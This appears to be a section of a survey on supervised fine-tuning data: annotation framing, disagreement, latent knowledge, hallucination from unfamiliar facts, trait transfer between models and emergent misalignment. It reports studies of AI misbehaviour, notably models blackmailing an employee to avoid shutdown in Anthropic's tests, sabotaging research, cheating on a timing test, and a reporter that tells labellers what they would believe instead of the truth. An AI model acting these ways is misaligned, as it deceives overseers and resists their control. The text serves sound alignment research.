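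In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people answer differently when asked whether an item has certain features than when asked whether it breaks a rule against them. The team wrote four simple codes, each prohibiting three features, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people in each of two groups judged every item. One group saw only the features and marked which were present, and the researchers counted any marked feature as a violation. The other group saw the rule and decided whether the item broke it.

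The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Verdicts differed significantly between the two conditions for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of comments, and a test at the 5% level could flag that many comments by chance.

Part of the gap could arise because three questions give an annotator three chances to report a violation by mistake. But annotators also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they had not seen the rule. Telling them the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

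Models trained on the feature labels learned the stricter standard. On new items, they predicted the direct judgments less accurately and reported more false violations. The loss in accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. Only the size of the loss is comparable, because these errors are systematic and more data would not remove them.

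The right labels depend on the purpose. A platform that wants to reproduce its moderators' verdicts should ask annotators for verdicts, while one that wants to find every comment containing an obscenity for review should ask whether each comment contains one. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset also disclose the exact question annotators answered, because later users can't recover it from the labels.

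### When annotators disagree

Annotators often answer the same question differently. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups the reasons into three categories: faults in the annotation process, such as unclear guidelines or careless work; ambiguity in the text itself; and differences in the annotators' perspectives.

Majority voting works well against careless mistakes. If each of five annotators independently errs on 20% of items, the majority is wrong on only 5.8%. But when annotators sincerely disagree, adding votes makes the label more stable by removing the minority's view more reliably. If 40% of people find a comment offensive, a panel of five will call it offensive about 32% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time.

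Here are invented votes from ten people on whether four comments about a religious group are offensive. Two of the ten belong to the group.

| Comment | "Offensive" votes from members (of 2) | "Offensive" votes from others (of 8) | Share | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 90% | Offensive |
| B | 1 | 3 | 40% | Not offensive |
| C | 2 | 2 | 40% | Not offensive |
| D | 0 | 1 | 10% | Not offensive |

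The lone dissents on A and D could be slips. Opinion on B is divided both inside and outside the group, which suggests that its wording is ambiguous. On C, both group members object and most of the others don't. The majority label is the same for B, C and D.

A soft label keeps the share of votes instead of the winner. If $q$ is the share that voted "offensive" and $p$ is the model's probability, the usual loss becomes

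$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. For comment B, the model learns to output 0.4, whereas the majority label would push it towards 0. A survey cited in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that soft labels generally improve calibration. They still treat B and C alike, though, because the share doesn't show who voted which way. A team that wants to tell them apart has to store each vote with some information about the voter, and it needs many such comments, since two members' votes on one comment prove little.

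This kind of disagreement is common enough to matter. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that annotators still disagreed as more ratings came in, and that noise alone could not explain the disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five new votes on items from a dataset that had one label for each pair of picture and sentence. The new majority matched the old label for 83% of the pairs marked as contradictions, but for only 69% of those marked as having a picture that supports the sentence.

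### One standard or many judgments

Röttger and colleagues (discussed in Balagopalan et al.) distinguish labelling projects that aim to train annotators to apply one written standard from those that aim to record how people's own beliefs vary. Instructions that mix the two aims produce labels that serve neither well, because nobody can tell whether a dissenting label is a mistake or an opinion.

One argument for a single standard is that a platform using the model has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect the same rule for everyone. A written standard also makes disagreement between annotators useful for quality control, since it means that an annotator misread the standard or that the standard is unclear. Without one, auditors have to write definitions before they can call any label wrong, as Larson and Leach did for their scanned documents.

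Those who want to keep the spread of answers reply that a single answer always favours someone. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, argues that majority voting usually imposes a Western, white and male perspective, and that average accuracy then hides poor performance for other users. A written standard is open to the same objection, because it replaces the majority's views with those of whoever wrote it. One alternative is to model each annotator separately. In jury learning, described in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, the people using the model choose how much weight each demographic group gets.

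That makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights. Group membership is also a crude guide to what a person thinks, and small groups supply few votes to learn from. The practical case for storing individual votes is stronger, whatever rule sets the final label, because a team can compute a majority label from them at any time but can't recover them from the label.

### Written behaviour specifications

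For chat models, the single standard is often a behaviour specification, a document that sets out how the model should respond, usually with reasons and worked examples. It can guide both the writing and the checking of training outputs:

1. The team finds the passages that apply to a prompt.
2. A writer or a teacher model answers the prompt with those passages in view. (A model can also revise an earlier response against the document.)
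3. A checker, again a person or a model, reads the prompt, the response and the passages, decides whether the response complies, and names any passage it breaks.
4. The team corrects or discards the failures and trains the student on the remaining pairs. If it leaves the specification out of the training prompts, the student has to learn the behaviour instead of looking it up.

Disputes are easier to resolve when checkers name the passage that supports their verdict. If two checkers cite the same sentence for opposite verdicts, the sentence needs rewriting, and the team knows which pairs to relabel. If neither can find a relevant passage, the response reflects its writer's guess about what the builders want.

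A checker's approval is weaker evidence when the same model wrote the response, because the model may misread the document the same way both times. The form of the check may also matter. A team might turn its specification into a list of prohibited features and reject any response that has one. If model checkers behave like the people in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, which would need testing, this method would reject more responses than asking whether each one breaks the specification. The student would then learn to avoid things its builders would have accepted.

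A specification also can't supply knowledge that the checker lacks. It may require true answers, but a checker can't enforce that without knowing which answers are true.

### When the labeller cannot tell

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what happens when a model has information that the people who label its training data lack. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans could end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a false picture. To predict that picture, the predictor presumably has to represent the trick somewhere in its computation.

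The builders therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it only on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer these cases correctly. The *direct translator* answers by putting the information in the predictor's internal state into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

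Write $y^*(x)$ for the truth, which the predictor is assumed to know, and $h(x)$ for what a person would believe. If every label is correct, then on every training input

$$h(x)=y^*(x)$$

so both reporters have zero loss. They differ only where a person would be fooled. In CoinRun, researchers could separate two such rules by moving the coin, but here a counterexample is an input with $h(x)\neq y^*(x)$, and a labeller who believes $h(x)$ will record $h(x)$, which rewards the human simulator. If labellers make predictable mistakes, the simulator even has the lower training loss.

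The argument doesn't establish that training would produce the simulator, only that the labels can't rule it out. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the translator, and for each they looked for a plausible situation in which it would fail:

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| One person stages tricks that would fool another, and labels them | The reporter simulates a more careful person, who checks for every trick that people could devise |
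| AI assistants improve people's understanding before they label | The predictor may learn things that would cost far more to teach to people |
| Training penalises complex reporters, because simulating a person is complex | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex still |
| Training penalises slow reporters | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the questions used in training |
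| Training penalises inconsistent answers across similar cases | The reporter may learn to keep its simulated answers consistent |

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a proposal if there is one plausible way it could fail, because its goal is a method that would work however capable the model became. A rejected method could still work in practice. The report describes the penalty on slow reporters as the hardest rejected proposal to dismiss, since a dataset with difficult enough questions might make honest translation the faster option.

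### Replies up to 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider agents that make the best possible choice under any change in their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent predicts the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, a training method may produce either an honest agent or one that predicts the evaluator.

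The second theorem assumes that the method doesn't favour any agent over others that do equally well in training. Real training does, since it tends to find some rules more easily than others. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it doesn't establish how often training produces an honest model. Answering that requires experiments, which have had mixed results so far.

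Some researchers look inside the model instead of relying on its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations could usually still recover the right answer. This is an easy test, however, because training a model to err on a keyword clearly favors keeping the right answer separate from the wrong one. Instead of using classifiers, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first leaves out.

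*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines how well a model's stated beliefs match its behavior. It reports that for the best models, the answer to a single question about probability has over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many responses. Weak models' answers are much less informative. The result for the best models is encouraging, but a model that consistently simulated human beliefs in everything it wrote could also pass this test.

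Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept flawed labels and tell the model about the flaw. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, and in use the prompt describes an ideal one. Fine-tuning a model on politically slanted articles lowered its even-handedness score from 82.0% to 49.8%. When each training prompt named the slant and the prompt after training named an unbiased evaluator, the model scored 64.8%, so the method undid a little under half of the damage. In a second experiment, on agreeing with users' wrong sums, it worked in six of nine training runs. The method also requires builders to describe what is wrong with their labels, which is difficult if they haven't noticed the flaw.

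A more radical reply does without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label its own training data. A search program looks for the set of labels that maximises

$$\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - I$$

where $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. A high score means that the model can predict each label from the others, as it could if they all reflected one concept it understood. The model then trains on these labels.

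On judging maths solutions and common misconceptions, the method matched training on correct labels. On guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with the method scored as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. But when the "better" of two poems was defined, without telling the model, as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. It finds a concept that already stands out to the model, and labels can score well even if that concept isn't truth.

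In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several unsupervised methods for this weakness, including a relative of Wen, Ankner and colleagues' algorithm that needs less compute, as well as classifiers trained only on easy questions. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from almost all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

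No method did consistently well, though one result suggests that larger models may help. When a classifier trained on simple number comparisons was tested on ranking malicious computer commands above safe ones, its AUC was 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training.

These failures were measurable because the right answers were known. A team would use such methods on questions whose answers nobody can check, so it couldn't tell if a model had learned political leaning instead of truth.

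## Why correct responses can still teach a language model the wrong thing

A response can pass every check and still teach the model something unwanted. The SFT loss counts every token of the recorded response, so the model learns its tone, format, confidence and background facts along with the answer. Suppose a prompt asks where a small village is, and the response correctly names the county. A model whose pretraining data never mentioned the village can lower its loss by memorising the county, or by becoming more likely to name a plausible county for any village.

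### Training on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether such pairs make a model give made-up answers. They used short factual questions and PaLM 2, a Google language model. To find out which facts the model could already supply, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and 36% of the facts in the question collection were unknown by this measure.

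They then built training sets of equal size in which every answer was correct and only the share of facts unknown to the model varied. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the point of best validation accuracy, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned only a few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they had done harm. A straight line fitted the results closely:

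$$\text{test accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points, and accuracy did fall from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period.

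Besides stopping training early or filtering out examples with facts the model doesn't know, a team can change the answers in those examples to "I don't know". With early stopping, a model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

This experiment used one model and one-line answers. In chat data, a single response can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts, so Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) edited responses claim by claim. They used gpt-5-mini to split each response into claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered every question twice. They kept a claim if at least two of its questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. Then gpt-5-mini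 rewrote each response to remove the claims that failed this test, about a fifth of the factual claims overall.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original responses wrote biographies in which Wikipedia supported 36% of the claims. Training on the edited responses raised this to 56%, but the model also declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000.

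### Guessing or forgetting

One of the two main explanations for the harm from unfamiliar facts is that the model learns to answer regardless of whether it has the knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues favour this view because the harm spread to kinds of question absent from training, for example from questions about where a place is to questions about who founded a company. A controlled test by Becker and colleagues also fits this view. They kept the prompts and the 302 refusals in the training data fixed and varied only the share of known facts in the other responses. The model declined 214 requests for biographies when all the facts were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were.

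The other explanation is that learning new facts makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts that the model had known well peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable when training used only known facts.

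Kaplan and colleagues then invented places and assigned each to a country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. Learning a million facts about the places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, compared with 0 to 4 points for the places with random identifiers. With 10,000 facts, two intermediate kinds of name lowered accuracy by intermediate amounts.

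A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Let $k$ be the vector that represents a place inside the network, and $u_y$ the vector for the answer $y$. Training on a new place with the answer $a$ changes the score of $y$ for an old place by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two places are inside the network. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, whereas a random identifier has less in common with Milan.

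The experiment doesn't rule out learned guessing, because a model could also learn to guess only about odd-looking names. Both effects may be real. Kaplan and colleagues used questions that the model always answered, so they couldn't observe changes in how often it declined.

Their remedies do support the forgetting account. Penalising the model for drifting from the output probabilities of a frozen earlier copy of itself cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also preserved the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard SFT and 1.7 points with the penalty.

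### Behaviour that follows the teacher

A teacher's responses can also pass on habits that are hard to spot in any one response. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team published an informal study of why filtering SFT data often fails to remove an unwanted behaviour. The team examined three behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Doubting the date:** The model summarises documents dated 2026. The score is how often it expresses scepticism, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year really is 2026.
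- **Blackmail:** A highly contrived scenario gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. The score is how often it does so.
- **Expressions of distress:** A user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong. Another model rates the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show these behaviours, and made four training sets that differed only in the responses. One set kept Olmo's original responses, which came from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The responses in the other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, one model per set. The team then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

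The student still doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but largely did neither when trained on Olmo's original responses. Across Gemini, Kimi and GLM, students' scores rose and fell with their teachers' scores, but students doubted the date less than their teachers did and blackmailed more.

Expressions of distress, by contrast, became less intense when the team replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, and it made little difference which teacher had written the responses.

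Olmo did not blackmail anyone, but this is weak evidence about its behaviour because it almost never noticed the opportunity. The version of Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions, and was the least likely to act on it. Olmo's responses therefore seem to have affected the model's tendency to blackmail, not only how often it noticed the opportunity.

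### Swapping responses and deleting them

To find out which responses mattered, the team mixed the Gemini and Olmo sets. When it chose responses at random, doubts about the date rose steadily with the share that came from Gemini. Replacing 7% of the Gemini responses at random should therefore reduce those doubts by about 7% of the difference between the two full sets.

But replacing a particular 7% made nearly all of it. The team picked out the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date and treated them separately from the rest:

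| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Doubts about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini | Present |
| Olmo | Olmo | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo | Absent |

The same pattern held for blackmail and the 540 prompts where either response involved role-play. In both cases, swapping the responses to a small set of prompts added or removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

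Deleting the date prompts leaves a gap in input coverage. No remaining example shows the student how to handle a date, so its behaviour there depends on what it generalises from the remaining Gemini responses. A replacement response shows the student what to do instead. The team also points out that replacing responses changes the model more than deleting them does, so some difference between the two is expected.

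The link between role-play and blackmail is less specific than the link between date prompts and doubts about the date. Almost every swap affected blackmail, and in one case 89 Gemini responses, less than 1% of the data, increased it. Apart from the swap of date prompts, no swap affected doubts about the date more than its size would predict.

The team had started with seven explanations for why filtering fails. The results weaken several of them:

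| Explanation | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the behaviour slip through the filter | Still possible |
| The teacher's traits pass through patterns unrelated to the content (subliminal learning) | Weakened, because teacher and student had different starting parameters and their scores did not match |
| SFT activates a whole "Gemini" persona learned in pretraining | Simple versions weakened, because the three behaviours did not change together |
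| The remaining responses imply an assistant that would also have the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on its pretraining prior | Unlikely for dates and blackmail, since changing only the responses changed both; possible for distress |
| Certain prompts cause the behaviour whatever the response | Unlikely for dates and blackmail for the same reason; possible for distress |
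| Pretraining fixes the behaviour whatever the SFT data | Contradicted for dates and blackmail; pretraining may contribute to distress |

The two remaining explanations for dates and blackmail are hard to separate, because a mild example of a behaviour is also a hint about what kind of assistant wrote it. The difference matters in practice because a more sensitive filter would help if mild examples are the cause, but would do little if the whole body of responses implies the trait.

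### How much of Gemini's behaviour comes from SFT

In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The released versions had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team used four kinds of test:

- dilemmas written to reveal misaligned decisions
- harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful
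- a programming task in which the model could cheat on a timing test
- 50,000 anonymised user prompts from Google's AI Studio

The SFT-only and released versions scored very similarly, which the team had not expected. It concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene, but warned that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. It also warned that many of the faults its graders flagged in the user data were probably false alarms. False alarms would make the two versions look more alike than they are.

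Reinforcement learning may still influence these behaviours even when scores are similar. If a teacher model acquired a behaviour through reinforcement learning, SFT on its responses can pass that behaviour on to the next model.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Emergent misalignment, described earlier as a kind of shortcut learning, is the spread of bad behaviour from insecure code to unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, up from 0% before fine-tuning. Some of these answers asserted that AI should enslave humans. For GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

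In a control experiment, training on the same responses did not cause similar misalignment when the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching, so the code alone was not responsible. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent the response seems to reveal. Whether a response is the intended output depends on the request, so a filter that checks only the responses can't distinguish the two datasets.

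The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and stronger when the test questions asked for answers in a format like that of the training data. Most of the datasets that produce it are at least partly synthetic. One study of incorrect answers written by people also found broad misalignment, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherent answers.

Ordinary tests can miss misalignment that remains after an attempted repair. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests. The models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training data.

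### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training responses that have no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*). A student model fine-tuned on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

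The researchers also used a teacher model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Student models trained on numbers it generated gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even after the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic test, the teacher solved school maths problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. About 8% of the students' answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

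Cloud and colleagues proved that this can happen when teacher and student start with the same parameters $\theta_0$. The argument is short if the student learns by minimising squared error. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and $J$ the matrix that turns a small change in parameters into a change in outputs on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, so one small step of imitation, of size $\epsilon$, changes the student by

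$$\Delta_S \approx \epsilon\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S \approx \epsilon\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's parameters never move against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs, and usually move partly in the same direction. The proof covers only a single small step, so it doesn't show how strong the trait becomes after full training.

In most of the experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they have the same starting parameters, but other mismatched pairs did not. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored dogs, the student named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1%.

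*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later varied the models' starting parameters, pretraining data, size and architecture, and found that subliminal learning doesn't require them to share any of these. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that the effect is strongest when the models share a base model, but that there is decent evidence for transfer between different base models.

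These newer results weaken one of Google DeepMind's arguments against subliminal learning, that its teacher and student had different starting parameters. The swap experiment is a better argument, because a signal unrelated to content would presumably also be present in the other 93% of Gemini's responses, so replacing only the responses about dates should not have removed the doubts.

Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Many of the experiments use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to this method. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* instead treats LoRA as one of several choices that favour simpler solutions by limiting how freely the model can fit the data.

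Most of the traits in these studies are simple preferences, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, according to Nature Asia. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the work to a skill. Its teacher model learned to count letters in words, then answered 11,000 general instructions. A student trained on those answers got better at counting letters only if it had the same base model as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses destroys the signal.

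### What counts as a high-quality response

These effects make it hard to score the quality of a response on its own. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four simple measures: example length, the ratio of response length to prompt length, the rarity of the words in the response, and how similar the prompt and response are in meaning. For each measure, they sorted the examples into low, middle and high groups of equal token count and trained a separate model on each group. With two base models and two datasets, this took 48 training runs.

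The length ratio was the most reliable guide to how well the trained model predicted the responses in held-out data. Similarity in meaning was also a good guide on one dataset, but on the other the group with middling similarity did best. That group also contained 49% of the examples with the highest length ratios. When Necula and colleagues removed those examples, the group lost its advantage.

The length ratio probably works because the SFT loss is computed on response tokens, so a higher ratio gives the model more predictions to learn from for the same total number of tokens. It therefore measures the amount of supervision more than its quality, and none of the four measures checks whether the response is right. The runs were also short, with one random seed each, and the scores another model gave the trained models' answers overlapped heavily between groups.

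Format can distort quality scores too. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote the same answers in four formats, including plain text and a JSON field. They tested two proposed quality scores that summarise the gradients an example produces. Neither could separate correct data from corrupted data, with AUCs between 0.40 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A third score, which uses the direction of the gradient, did better overall but mostly detected changes in format. This score measured how well examples matched their own task, and averaged 0.978 for correct data, 0.971 after the labels were shuffled, and 0.365 after only the format was changed.

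Benchmark scores also depend on answer format and length limits. Changing only the answer format moved the accuracy of a model that had not been fine-tuned by up to 70 points on a set of science questions and by 22.5 points on average across six tasks. Fine-tuning in one format could raise accuracy by more than 40 points in that format and hardly at all in others. On school maths problems, Gan and colleagues found that fine-tuning seemed to help, but when they corrected the limit on answer length, they saw that it had done serious harm. A team that compares training datasets using only one answer format and one length limit may therefore choose the data that best fits those test settings.

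Even when a judge rates two sets of responses equally, one can train better students. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, wanted the teacher's responses to contain less of its own pretrained knowledge. They generated each response by choosing the token $v$ with the highest score

$$\log P_{\text{post}}(v)-\log P_{\text{pre}}(v)$$

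from those that the finished teacher considers reasonably likely. $P_{\text{post}}$ is the finished teacher's probability and $P_{\text{pre}}$ that of its pretrained version. A token with a probability of 0.4 after post-training and 0.1 before it scores 1.39, and beats a token with 0.5 both times, which scores 0.

The judge's scores for these responses were distributed much like those for ordinary ones. Yet students trained on them did better on WildBench in all nine teacher-student combinations, by an average of 3.6 points. On MT-Bench, a smaller test, they did better in only five of the nine. Ichinose and colleagues attribute the gains to the suppression of pretrained knowledge. This fits the findings on unfamiliar facts, but they did not count the unfamiliar facts in the responses.

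### Stronger teachers and better students

In SFT, as in on-policy distillation, a better teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a technical report by Motif Technologies, compares two sources of extra training data for a reasoning model. The model scored 51.8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, without the extra data, 63.7% with responses from a 36-billion-parameter teacher, and 33.9% with responses from a 120-billion-parameter one. The company suspects that the larger teacher's reasoning was too different from the student's, though it did not test this separately.

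Broader comparisons also find that a larger teacher model doesn't reliably produce a better student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B. The study found no simple rule for predicting a good teacher from its size or model family. Weak teachers could also fail, especially with stronger students.

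The best teacher can depend on how hard the example is. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared teachers with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter teacher produced the best student on hard examples, and the 3-billion-parameter teacher produced the best student on easy examples. The smallest teacher's responses to the easy examples were the most natural for the student, but too many of them were wrong.

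The best teacher also depends on the training stage. In *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models from Mistral, the smaller of two teachers was better for pretraining, but the students benefited from a more capable teacher in post-training. Responses from a teacher tuned to human preferences were always substantially better than those from its SFT-only version.

The most direct way to choose a teacher is to train a small trial student on each candidate's responses. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a score that takes less compute, based on the gradients that a teacher's responses produce in the student. On maths reasoning, this score predicted the student's final accuracy better than the teacher's own accuracy did. But gradients also depend heavily on answer format, so teams using such a score should have all the teachers answer in the same format.

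## A case with both faults: safety training for chat, deployment as an agent

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of what AI agents do when their goals conflict with their operators' wishes. In the best-known test, a fictional scenario, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to decommission the agent. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown.

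Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this behaviour mainly to a gap in input coverage. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tool use. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but Claude 4 could also act through tools, for example by sending email. Training the model on scenarios like the tests helped only modestly until the researchers also improved the responses in the training data. Before these changes, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to a shorter version of the post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

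### Three explanations for the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues started with three hypotheses:

- Safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from the rest of the training, which teaches abilities such as coding.
- Safety training had left gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

They now think the third is largely responsible. The test prompt reads like the opening of a dramatic story, and the web text used in pretraining includes plenty of science fiction in which AI systems behave badly. A model with no clear training on how to act as an agent may continue the story the way such stories usually go.

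One piece of evidence is that, in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. Safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, and apparently less of this carried over to an AI with a different name.

A second experiment changed the prior directly. The team trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat fine-tuning. None of the stories were written to resemble the tests. The model misbehaved significantly less than one that had the same fine-tuning but no stories.

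The team also trained a smaller model with a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training, using mostly alignment data. The rate of misaligned choices fell slightly and then levelled off early. If this training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen.

That result counts against the first hypothesis but is weaker evidence about the second, because the run left out most of the training for coding and other abilities. The stories' success doesn't prove the cause either, since they might reduce blackmail whatever caused it. The diagnosis may also not apply to other model families, since Google DeepMind's teacher-swapping study suggests that such a fallback is unlikely to have caused Gemini's blackmail.

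### Training on scenarios like the tests

The obvious fix was to add the missing inputs. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the tests. In each, an AI assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system. Another model then checked the assistant's responses and kept only those in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. This left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens.

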